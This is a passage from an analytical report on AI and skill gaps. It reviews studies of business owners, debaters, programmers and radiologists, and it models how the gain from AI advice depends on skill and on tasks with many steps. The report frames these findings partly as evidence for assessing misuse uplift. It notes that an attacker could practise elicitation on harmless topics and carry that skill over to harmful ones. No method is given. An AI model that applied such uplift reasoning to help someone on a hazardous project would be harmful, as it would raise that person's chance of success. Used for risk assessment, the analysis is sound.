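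We can't tell from the experiment whether better students judged the material better or simply learned the new tool faster, since fewer than half had used ChatGPT before and 20 minutes is a short time. The result is more credible because Roldán-Monés planned to test for a difference by ability before collecting the data. The registered question in AEA RCT Registry's *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates* was whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skills, and the result was the opposite.

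### Skill with the AI itself

Anand and Idan (2026) argue in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that skill at working with AI is a better predictor of who gains than skill in the subject. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and asked them to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One randomly chosen group could study only with the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

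"AI interaction competence" significantly predicted how much students gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge of the topic did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them over several exchanges. It includes *elicitation*, which means getting the best help a model can give. Students who knew little about the topic gained a lot if they had this competence and much less if they didn't.

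If this result holds up, asking whether novices gain more than experts is not enough, because two novices who know equally little about a subject could gain very different amounts. It would also mean an attacker could practise elicitation on harmless topics and then use that skill on a harmful one.

There are several reasons to doubt it, though:

- **The measure is unclear.** Anand and Idan list competence among the things students rated for themselves before the study. Later they write that students were not asked to rate it and that they inferred it from behaviour. A self-rating might measure little more than confidence.
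- **More people dropped out of one group.** Twenty students without ChatGPT left before the final exam, against nine with it, and the analysis includes only those who stayed. If the weaker or less motivated students in one group were likelier to leave, the groups were no longer alike.
- **The subject was AI.** Someone who is good at using chatbots has probably picked up some knowledge of how they work, including their typical mistakes. Skill with AI might matter less to a student learning about bridges.

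The sample may also have been too small to rule out an effect of prior knowledge. In Anand and Idan's plot of the gains, students who began with very little knowledge seemed to get no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT, while those with moderate knowledge seemed to do better with it. They suggest that people need some grounding to know what to ask and to notice when an explanation is wrong. This pattern is only exploratory, but it fits the idea that partly skilled people can gain more than complete novices.

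Anand and Idan also gave some of the novices with ChatGPT a roadmap of topics to study, in a sensible order. These novices averaged 45% in the exam, against 38% for those with ChatGPT alone. The roadmap seemed to help most those who were less competent with AI, though both findings fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A plan written by someone else may therefore partly make up for a user's low competence with AI.

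The Kenyan data offer some evidence that experience with AI isn't decisive. About 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, and the adviser's effect on them was not detectably different from its effect on the others. (Confusingly, the researchers' article for managers says that 80% had never used any generative AI tool.) But people who use a chatbot often may still use it badly.

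### Senior and junior programmers

Results for programmers are mixed. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, less experienced developers gained more from AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and found that more experienced developers gained more.

Daniotti and colleagues had no record of who used AI, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell AI-written code from human-written code. The training examples were functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that people had written in the programming language Python, mostly before capable AI tools existed, and AI versions of the same functions. To make the AI versions, one language model described each function in English and another wrote a new function from the description.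 The researchers then applied the classifier to code that about 160,000 developers had contributed between 2019 and 2024. It classified 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024 as AI-written.

The researchers compared each American developer's work at different times, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI-written code from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. A commit is a saved set of changes, which might be a single corrected line or a large new feature. Senior developers made 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant increase, even though they used AI more. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

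In an earlier version of the same paper, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) also found that less experienced programmers used AI more, but did not report its effect by seniority. They reasoned that, other things being equal, heavier use would narrow the gap between junior and senior workers, which points to the opposite conclusion. This was sensible, but it assumed that both groups got the same benefit from each piece of AI-written code.

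This study is large but observational. A senior developer might start using AI at the same time as starting an ambitious project, and the project could explain the extra commits. Commit counts are also a poor measure of quality. A junior developer who used AI to make better commits, but not more of them, would show no gain. We also don't know whether the classifier is equally accurate for both groups. If junior developers' own code more often resembles AI's, errors in measuring their AI use would make their benefit look smaller. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers find mistakes in AI-written code faster, which is reasonable, but they didn't observe anyone checking code.

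The randomised experiments by Cui and colleagues are better evidence that access to an assistant caused a gain, but the GitHub data used by Daniotti and colleagues cover many more people and a longer period. The experiments estimated the effect of having an assistant available, while Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect of using more AI code. Neither pattern is well enough established to treat as a general rule for programming.

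Both also mostly concern tools that suggest code, and programmers have since moved towards *agents*, AI systems that can edit files, run programs and fix errors over many steps. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, Suproteem Sarkar (2025) studied users of Cursor, an AI coding tool. Junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions for the next bit of code, while senior developers were more likely to accept an agent's work. This suggests experience may matter more when a person hands over a whole task and has to describe it properly. But developers who accept more code don't necessarily gain more from it, because senior developers might give agents easier tasks and junior developers might be right to reject what they get.

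### Experienced developers who slowed down

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

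The developers knew the work extremely well but could not tell whether AI was helping them. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

This trial can't show that AI helps novices more than experts, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that, because everyone in it was an expert. Novices given the same tasks might have gained a great deal, since they had so much to learn about the projects. They might also have lost more than the experts did by trusting code that didn't fit, or failed to finish at all. Within the trial, developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, much as the support agents gained least on the problems they had met most often. This is only a hint about novices, because even on less familiar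 tasks the developers had far more experience than a novice starting out.

The 19% figure is also out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the trial's problems in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both margins of error included no change.

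METR didn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to join, and METR was also paying less than before. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the gain. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much.

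This selection could also distort comparisons between skill levels. If experts refuse to work without AI on the tasks where it helps them most, while novices will attempt any task for the fee, a trial will understate the experts' gain and make AI look more equalising than it is.

### The paper about materials scientists

For several months the best-known evidence that AI favours the most skilled came from Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, choosing at random which teams got it first. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, with the top researchers nearly doubling their output and the bottom third hardly benefiting. According to the paper, this was because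 the best scientists could tell which of the AI's proposals were worth testing, while the others wasted time on bad ones.

In May 2025, after a confidential internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be removed from the website that hosted it and withdrawn from consideration at an economics journal. MIT also said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It cited student privacy and did not publicly explain what was wrong with the data. The paper had seemed convincing because it reported a large sample, random timing, real scientists and a plausible reason for the result. Newspapers had covered it and leading economists had praised it.

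The paper therefore doesn't belong in a count of studies in which the most skilled gained most, though MIT's statement isn't evidence that top scientists gain less. The paper's explanation resembles the one Otis and colleagues give about choosing good advice, but support for that explanation now has to come from the Kenya study and the other studies alone.

Losing that study matters a good deal for the question of misuse because, of all the studies cited for the gap-widening effect, it was the closest to laboratory research, where a scientist must pick a proposal, make something and see whether it works. The remaining evidence is one good randomised experiment on small businesses, in which weaker performers clearly lost and stronger ones may have gained; a small debating experiment; and a large but non-random study of public code. These studies show that AI doesn't always help the least skilled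 most, but they don't establish that top scientists gain most.

### What do these studies have in common?

Four features might explain why more-skilled people gained more from AI in these settings: the task was open-ended, people had to select from the AI's advice, the project was long, or errors were costly. Customer support and the Argentine office task, where AI narrowed the gap between more- and less-skilled people, serve as comparisons.

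| Setting | Open-ended task? | Advice to select from? | Long project? | Costly errors? | Who gained more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenyan businesses | Yes | Yes, about 24 suggestions | Yes, about two months | Yes, the owner's money | Stronger owners |
| Student debates | Yes | Yes | No, one session | No, only points | Stronger debaters |
| Public code | Often | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Senior developers |
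| Learning about language models | Partly | Yes | No, three days | No | People skilled with AI |
| Customer support | Rarely | Yes, but one reply at a time | No, about 40 minutes | Rarely | Weaker agents |
| Argentine office task | Partly | A little | No, about 20 minutes | No | Less-educated people |

The explanation that fits best is that more-skilled people gain more when the task is open-ended. The experiments in Kenya and Argentina are especially useful to compare because both were about advice for small businesses. The Argentine participants had a short report containing everything they needed, and graders marked what they wrote. The Kenyan owners had to work out what their problem was, and the success of their solution depended on customers. Advice that read well was enough to score well in the Argentine experiment, but not enough to help a Kenyan owner sell more car washes.

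Having to select from the advice explains the pattern less well. Support agents also chose which suggestions to use, and ignored most of them, yet the weakest agents gained most. Perhaps selection matters only when much of the advice is bad for the person receiving it. In the consulting task beyond GPT-4's ability, bad advice misled many highly trained people. There is even less evidence that long projects or costly errors matter, because the debates had neither and still favoured the stronger students. The Kenya study had all of these features, so we can't tell from its result which one mattered.

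The studies were sorted by these features after their results were known. With so few studies and four loosely defined features, some combination would probably seem to separate the studies where AI widened gaps from those where it narrowed them. Some of the entries are also judgement calls, and people who know how a study turned out tend to make the call that fits their explanation. A proper test would change one feature at a time. For example, researchers could give weak and strong business owners the same problem and the same AI, then randomly assign each owner to see either one well-chosen suggestion or that suggestion mixed in with twenty others. If weaker owners are held back by trouble choosing good suggestions, they should do much worse with twenty-one suggestions than with one, while stronger owners should do about equally well with either.

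## Why does AI narrow some skill gaps and widen others?

AI narrows a skill gap when it supplies knowledge that skilled people already have and others lack. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with AI got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. An experienced rheumatologist would probably have gained much less, having seen the disease before.

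Skilled people have other advantages, though. They may know what to ask and so get better answers (elicitation), and they may notice more of the AI's mistakes (error detection). They may also do more with good advice, as the stronger business owners in Kenya seemed to. All three advantages tend to widen the gap, and simple arithmetic helps show when they outweigh the knowledge that AI gives beginners.

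### A formula for one step

Suppose someone making the wedding cake has to choose an oven temperature, and only one temperature is right. Without AI, the person is right with probability $s$. The AI is right with probability $a$, and we assume for now that its mistakes are independent of the person's. The person has an answer in mind, sees the AI's answer, and decides whether to switch.

| Who is right? | How often | What happens |
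| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $sa$ | Nothing changes |
| Only the AI | $(1-s)a$ | With probability $h$ the person switches, and gains a right answer |
| Only the person | $s(1-a)$ | With probability $f$ the person switches, and loses a right answer |
| Neither | $(1-s)(1-a)$ | The answer stays wrong |

It may be useful to think of $h$ as "helped" and $f$ as "fooled". The gain from AI is the right answers gained minus the right answers lost:

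$$G = (1-s)ah - s(1-a)f$$

Researchers can measure both probabilities by having people answer a question, see a language model's advice and then answer again, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does. A high $f$ means over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, and a low $h$ means under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice.

Here are some invented numbers for a good AI and a poor one:

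| | $a$ | $s$ | $h$ | $f$ | Gain | Accuracy with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice, good AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.54 | 0.74 |
| Expert, good AI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.11 | 0.91 |
| Novice, poor AI | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.09 | 0.29 |
| Partly skilled person, poor AI | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Careful expert, poor AI | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.83 |
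| Careless expert, poor AI | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.35 |

With the good AI, the novice gains about five times as much as the expert, even though the expert is much better at rejecting bad advice. The novice is usually wrong without help, so the AI has many mistakes to correct.

The poor AI misleads the novice and the partly skilled person equally often, but only the partly skilled person ends up worse off, because the novice rarely had a right answer to abandon. Poor error detection therefore does the most harm to people who would often have been right without the AI, and the careless expert loses the most. The same AI can also narrow one skill gap while widening another. Here, the partly skilled person's lead over the novice shrinks from 30 points to 3, while the careful expert's lead over the partly skilled person grows from 30 points to 51.

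If people always accept the AI's answer, $h$ and $f$ are both 1 and the gain is $a - s$. Everyone then has accuracy $a$, and the skill gap on that step disappears. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment came close to always accepting, since most submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will follow both equally often. If that person follows a share $d$ of all advice, the gain is $d(a-s)$, which is positive only when the AI is better than the person. Distrusting AI in general can't replace error detection, because it reduces the gains from good advice along with the losses from bad advice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of workers who underestimate AI.

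### When does the gap widen?

Adding the gain to the person's unaided accuracy and rearranging gives

$$\text{accuracy with AI} = ah + s\,[\,1 - ah - (1-a)f\,].$$

The part in square brackets is always between 0 and 1. If $a$, $h$ and $f$ are the same for everyone, someone who is 10 points better than a colleague without AI can therefore be at most 10 points better with it. AI then never widens the gap, however bad it is. (A bad AI narrows the gap mostly by making the best people worse.)

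AI widens the gap only if skilled people get better answers from it, accept more of the good ones, reject more of the bad ones, or do more with each right answer. The formula leaves out the last possibility because it counts every right answer equally. In the good-AI example, an expert would have to get nearly five times as much value from each extra right answer to benefit as much as the novice.

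Medicine is a good field for testing the first three possibilities because researchers often know the right diagnosis and can recruit people with very different amounts of experience. But most of the medical studies grade people's answers without tracking what people then do with them, so they are poorly suited to testing the last possibility.

### Asking the right question

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a short written scenario. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

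According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% in the control group. People chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and access to a model made no significant difference.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, largely because people left out details that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which made it harder for the model to suggest other causes.

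An even bigger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. On average, incomplete questions and misunderstandings accounted for a loss of about 26 percentage points, and failure to pick out the right suggestion accounted for at least another 34.

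These results also expose a weakness in the formula, which assumes that AI adds to a person's own work, when it can also replace it. Suppose that people are right 47% of the time without a chatbot, and that the chatbot offers a relevant condition 69% of the time. The largest possible loss is then 0.47 × 0.31, or about 15 points, and it occurs only if people abandon every right answer of their own and never accept one from the chatbot. The actual loss was at least 12.5 points, so people would have had to come close to doing that, which is hard to believe. More likely, many of them never formed the answer they would otherwise have had, because they talked to the chatbot instead of looking up their symptoms.

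Everyone in the study was a member of the public, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have asked better questions. An earlier trial with 50 doctors gives some reason to doubt that they would. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Medical training evidently didn't enable the doctors to use the tool fully. This fits Anand and Idan's claim that skill with AI is partly separate from skill in the subject, though the doctors might have asked good questions and then rejected good answers.

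Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Users would need less elicitation skill with a newer chatbot that reliably asked for missing symptoms. But improving only the chatbot's medical knowledge might not help people much in naming relevant conditions, since the old models could already name one in nearly every case. The old models had more room to improve at choosing a course of action, which they got right only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario.

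The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model simulating each patient. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. An AI developer who tests for misuse with simulated novices instead of human ones could easily misjudge how real novices would perform.

### Noticing bad advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

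| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists were within 3 points of each other when the advice was good and 26 points apart when it was bad. Expertise gave only partial protection, since even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was bad.

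The figures don't separate the ability to catch the AI's errors from the ability to read X-rays, because everyone received suggestions and the experiment didn't measure accuracy without them. The most experienced radiologists might have done better after bad suggestions simply because they were better at reading X-rays. For that to explain the whole difference, they would have to be 2.3 times as accurate as the inexperienced group without AI. That seems unlikely among qualified radiologists, although skill at reading X-rays probably explains some of the difference.

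*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI raised a false alarm. Without AI, readers at all three levels of experience correctly rated those scans as unremarkable 60 to 63% of the time. When shown the false alarm, the inexperienced readers did so only 23% of the time and the moderately experienced ones 47%, while the very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

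Since the groups started at the same level, the formula gives a rough estimate of how often the AI's errors misled each one. $f$ is about 0.63 for the inexperienced readers, 0.22 for the moderately experienced and zero for the very experienced. With only nine readers, the exact values aren't reliable. But the experiment supports the idea that experience improves readers' ability to detect the AI's errors, not just their accuracy without it.

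Bad advice can also change what people do after they have judged the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorized the scan correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. So someone who passes a knowledge test may still act on bad advice.

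The effort needed to check an answer also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its answers become harder to verify. Novices are at a disadvantage even if they are as suspicious as experts, because experts can often check from memory what novices would have to research.

### Does experience predict who gains?

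Even if experienced people are better at rejecting bad advice, they may not gain more from AI overall. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse, but none of years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who would improve.

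Less accurate radiologists didn't consistently gain more either. The better ones generally remained better when everyone had AI.

The AI's accuracy was a better guide to whether it helped radiologists. Radiologists and the AI both estimated the chance of each abnormality on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' estimates moved closer to the truth by 0.7 points on average. When the AI's estimate was more than 80 points off, their estimates moved 17 points further away.

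These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because experienced people follow fewer wrong suggestions but also have fewer mistakes for AI to correct. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time alone, and follows half of all suggestions whether right or wrong, gains 5 points. A better radiologist who is right 75% of the time alone, and follows half of the right suggestions but only 15% of the wrong ones, also gains 5 points. A study that measured only their overall gains would find no effect of skill.

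Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some evidence of this kind of cancellation among 227 radiologists. He separated accuracy from calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Once he accounted for calibration, the less accurate radiologists gained significantly more from AI. In an earlier image-classification experiment he describes, members of the public who were better calibrated gained more than equally able people who weren't. Someone who knows how often they are right can better judge when to switch. But calibration was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between people could explain the result.

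Reviews of other kinds of medical imaging don't show a consistent pattern. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pools studies of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians with AI were still less accurate than seniors with AI after adjustment for the type of scan. The seniors probably started out more accurate, so this doesn't show that they gained more from AI.

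Yu and colleagues also show how a study can find a gap-narrowing effect that isn't there. A radiologist who does unusually badly on a set of scans has probably had some bad luck, and will tend to do better next time with or without AI (*regression to the mean*). When they used the same scans to measure both unaided skill and improvement, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more from AI, but when they used separate scans, the evidence for this disappeared.

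Regression to the mean is the most serious problem in studies that test the same people before and after they get AI. A randomised control group, such as Noy and Zhang's, guards against it because people who first scored low through bad luck also improve in that group, without AI. The narrowing in their experiment therefore isn't just regression to the mean.

### When the AI is better than its user

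Research beyond medicine helps show how the balance depends on the AI's ability. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

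The average combines sharply different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, though better than the people alone.

One experiment they describe used AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. With AI, people spotting fake hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69%, and people identifying birds improved from 81% to 90%. In the formula, people could get the hotel result without detecting any of the AI's errors, by following 78% of its answers. The same habit would have made people worse at identifying birds, because they were already more accurate than the AI. To reach 90%, they must have kept at least three-quarters of their right answers when the AI disagreed, assuming that their mistakes were independent of the AI's.

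This supports the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging advice about it. But the comparison is between different tasks, not between weak and strong people on the same task, and advice about a bird may just be easier to check than advice about a review.

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classified things or made predictions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI again helped people more when it was better than they were. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers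 checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, the close match with the earlier result suggests that generative AI hasn't removed the problem of combining human and machine judgement.

As AI becomes more reliable, detecting its errors should matter less on each step. Bad advice can lower someone's chance of getting a step right by at most $s(1-a)$, where $s$ is their chance of getting it right alone and $a$ is the AI's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, an expert who is right 80% of the time alone loses only 4 percentage points, even if they are fooled whenever the AI is wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly shows, in a more elaborate mathematical setting, that knowing where an AI fails becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable.

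Better AI should therefore tend to favour less-skilled people on any single step where they can use its full ability. As AI improves, rejecting its good advice becomes a worse mistake than following its bad advice. Novices rejecting good advice may be one reason why standalone models often outscored the novices they assisted in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

Two things limit this prediction. An AI that is right 95% of the time on well-documented questions may be right much less often on obscure ones, and a novice may not know which kind of question they are asking. Small error rates also add up when a task has many steps.

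### What the formula leaves out

**Shared mistakes.** The formula treats the AI's mistakes as unrelated to the person's, but both are likely to fail on hard questions. This overlap matters much more for experts. In the good-AI example, the expert and the AI are each right 80% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same questions, the AI can't correct any of the expert's mistakes, and the expert's gain falls from 11 points to zero. The novice still gains 54 points, because the gain for someone who follows good and bad advice equally often depends only on how much more accurate the AI is overall. An AI trained on the same textbooks the experts studied would therefore be more likely to narrow the gap than one that had information they lacked.

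**Feedback from the world.** A programmer can run code to see whether it works. Suppose the partly skilled person with the poor AI could quickly try both oven temperatures on a spare cake. They would always keep the right answer if they or the AI had it, so $h$ would be 1 and $f$ would be 0. They would gain 15 points instead of losing 18. In general the gain would be $(1-s)a$, which is largest for the least skilled. Feedback that is fast, clear and easy to get can replace the judgement that a novice lacks. When feedback takes days, or only an expert can interpret it, skilled people keep more of their advantage.

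**Learning.** With practice, people may get better at the task itself, as the support agents seem to have done. They may also get better at asking an AI questions and recognising its typical mistakes. But they may stop practising what the AI does for them. Yu and colleagues couldn't test whether radiologists got better at using AI as they saw more cases, and the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

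## Does the answer depend on how the gain is measured?

On a single step, a good AI mostly helps less-skilled people. But a hazardous project has many steps, and researchers can measure the gain across them in several ways. The measure they choose can determine which group appears to benefit most, even if they agree on every fact.

### Making a violin

Suppose three people each try to make a violin, which is worthless if any of five steps goes wrong. Three of the steps are knowledge steps: choosing the wood, the thickness of the plates and the varnish. The other two, carving and gluing, depend on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from others and find hard to put into words.

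The novice has never worked with wood. The partly skilled person is a cabinetmaker with good hands who knows no more about violins than the novice does. The expert makes violins for a living. AI improves their chances on the knowledge steps and does nothing for their carving or gluing. These are invented chances of success, without AI and then with it:

| | Each knowledge step | Each hands-on step | Average step score | Completion rate |
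| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.16 → 0.46 | 0.00008 → 0.0034 |
| Partly skilled person | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 → 0.66 | 0.003 → 0.123 |
| Expert | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.184 → 0.262 |

The *completion rate* is the share of people who finish a whole multi-step task. If success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on another, the completion rate is the chances of success on the five steps multiplied together. For the novice without AI, that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1.

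Who gained most depends on the measure:

| Measure | Novice | Partly skilled person | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in average step score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Completion rate with AI, as a multiple of the rate without it | 43 | 43 | 1.4 |
| Rise in completion rate, in percentage points | 0.3 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| Completion rate with AI | 0.3% | 12.3% | 26.2% |

The novice's chances rise 43-fold with AI, but this is the smallest rise in percentage points. Out of 100,000 attempts, novices would finish 8 violins without AI and 343 with it, while cabinetmakers would go from 288 to 12,348. The ratio is the same for both groups because AI doesn't change either group's chance of succeeding at the hands-on work, so that chance cancels out.

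AI also narrows the gap between novice and expert in average step score, from 0.56 to 0.32, but widens the gap in completion rate, from 18 to 26 percentage points.

For misuse, the percentage-point rise in the success rate is usually the most useful of these measures, because multiplying it by the number of people who would try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio means little unless the baseline success rate is also reported.

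Researchers may not be able to measure completion among novices. If they gave AI to 50 novices like this one, there would be an 84% chance that nobody finished. They would probably see no completions with or without AI and miss the 43-fold improvement. This is a good reason to grade the steps, as some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended for complex tasks. But researchers should then report each step separately, because an average of 0.46 hides the fact that the novice still fails at carving nine times out of ten.

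### When one failure spoils everything

The violin follows the logic of Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The theory takes its name from the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer's formula for expected production is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives task $i$ on average, $n$ is the number of tasks, $k^{\alpha}$ is the contribution of equipment and other capital, and $B$ is output per worker when everything goes perfectly. The term in brackets multiplies the $q_i$ together, so if any one of them is close to zero, excellent work on the other tasks can't make up for it.

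Multiplying the chances of success at each step turns modest differences in skill into large differences in results. Without AI, the violin maker is four times as likely as the cabinetmaker to get a knowledge step right, but 64 times as likely to finish. Multiplication also makes help with one task more valuable to people who do the other tasks well. The novice and the cabinetmaker get identical help from AI, but it raises the cabinetmaker's completion rate by 36 times as much as the novice's, because the cabinetmaker has a 36% chance of carving and gluing successfully and the novice has a 1% chance.

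Kremer assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts such work with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Customer support, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it, is closer to foolproof, because one bad chat doesn't undo the good ones. When a novice makes a violin, however, getting more of the steps right adds almost nothing to the result until the carving improves.

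Much real work falls between these two cases. A slightly misshapen violin may still be playable, and Kremer's $q_i$ can describe a task that always reduces the product's value by 5% as easily as one that ruins the product 5% of the time. Whether workplace results carry over to a hazardous project depends partly on how much a mistake damages that project.

### How far the assumptions matter

The violin figures depend heavily on assumptions, and changing one at a time shows which results are fragile. These are the rises in completion rate, in percentage points:

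| Change to the example | Novice | Partly skilled person | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| Everyone gets three tries at each step | 5.9 | 70.5 | 1.8 |
| Anyone who succeeds at a harder step also succeeds at every easier one | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| There is a fourth knowledge step | 0.2 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| The expert starts at 0.7 on knowledge steps | 0.3 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repeated attempts make the biggest difference. With three tries, the novice gains more than the expert, who would nearly always get the knowledge steps right anyway. But people can only retry a step if they notice that it failed and have the resources to repeat it. Kremer describes a version of the theory in which work passes through stages and workers catch defective items before putting more effort into them. In that version, mistakes at later stages do more damage because they destroy the work done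 in earlier ones. An amateur who ruins the last step of a long project may have to start over.

The third row drops the assumption that the steps are independent, so completion depends only on each person's hardest step. For the novice, that step is carving or gluing, with or without AI, so AI does not help the novice finish.

Independence can also fail because members of a group differ in skill. Suppose one novice in ten always carves and glues well and the other nine never do. The group's average chance of success at each hands-on step is still 0.1, but the completion rate with AI is 3.4%, ten times the figure in the original example. A few talented novices could therefore matter much more than the typical one.

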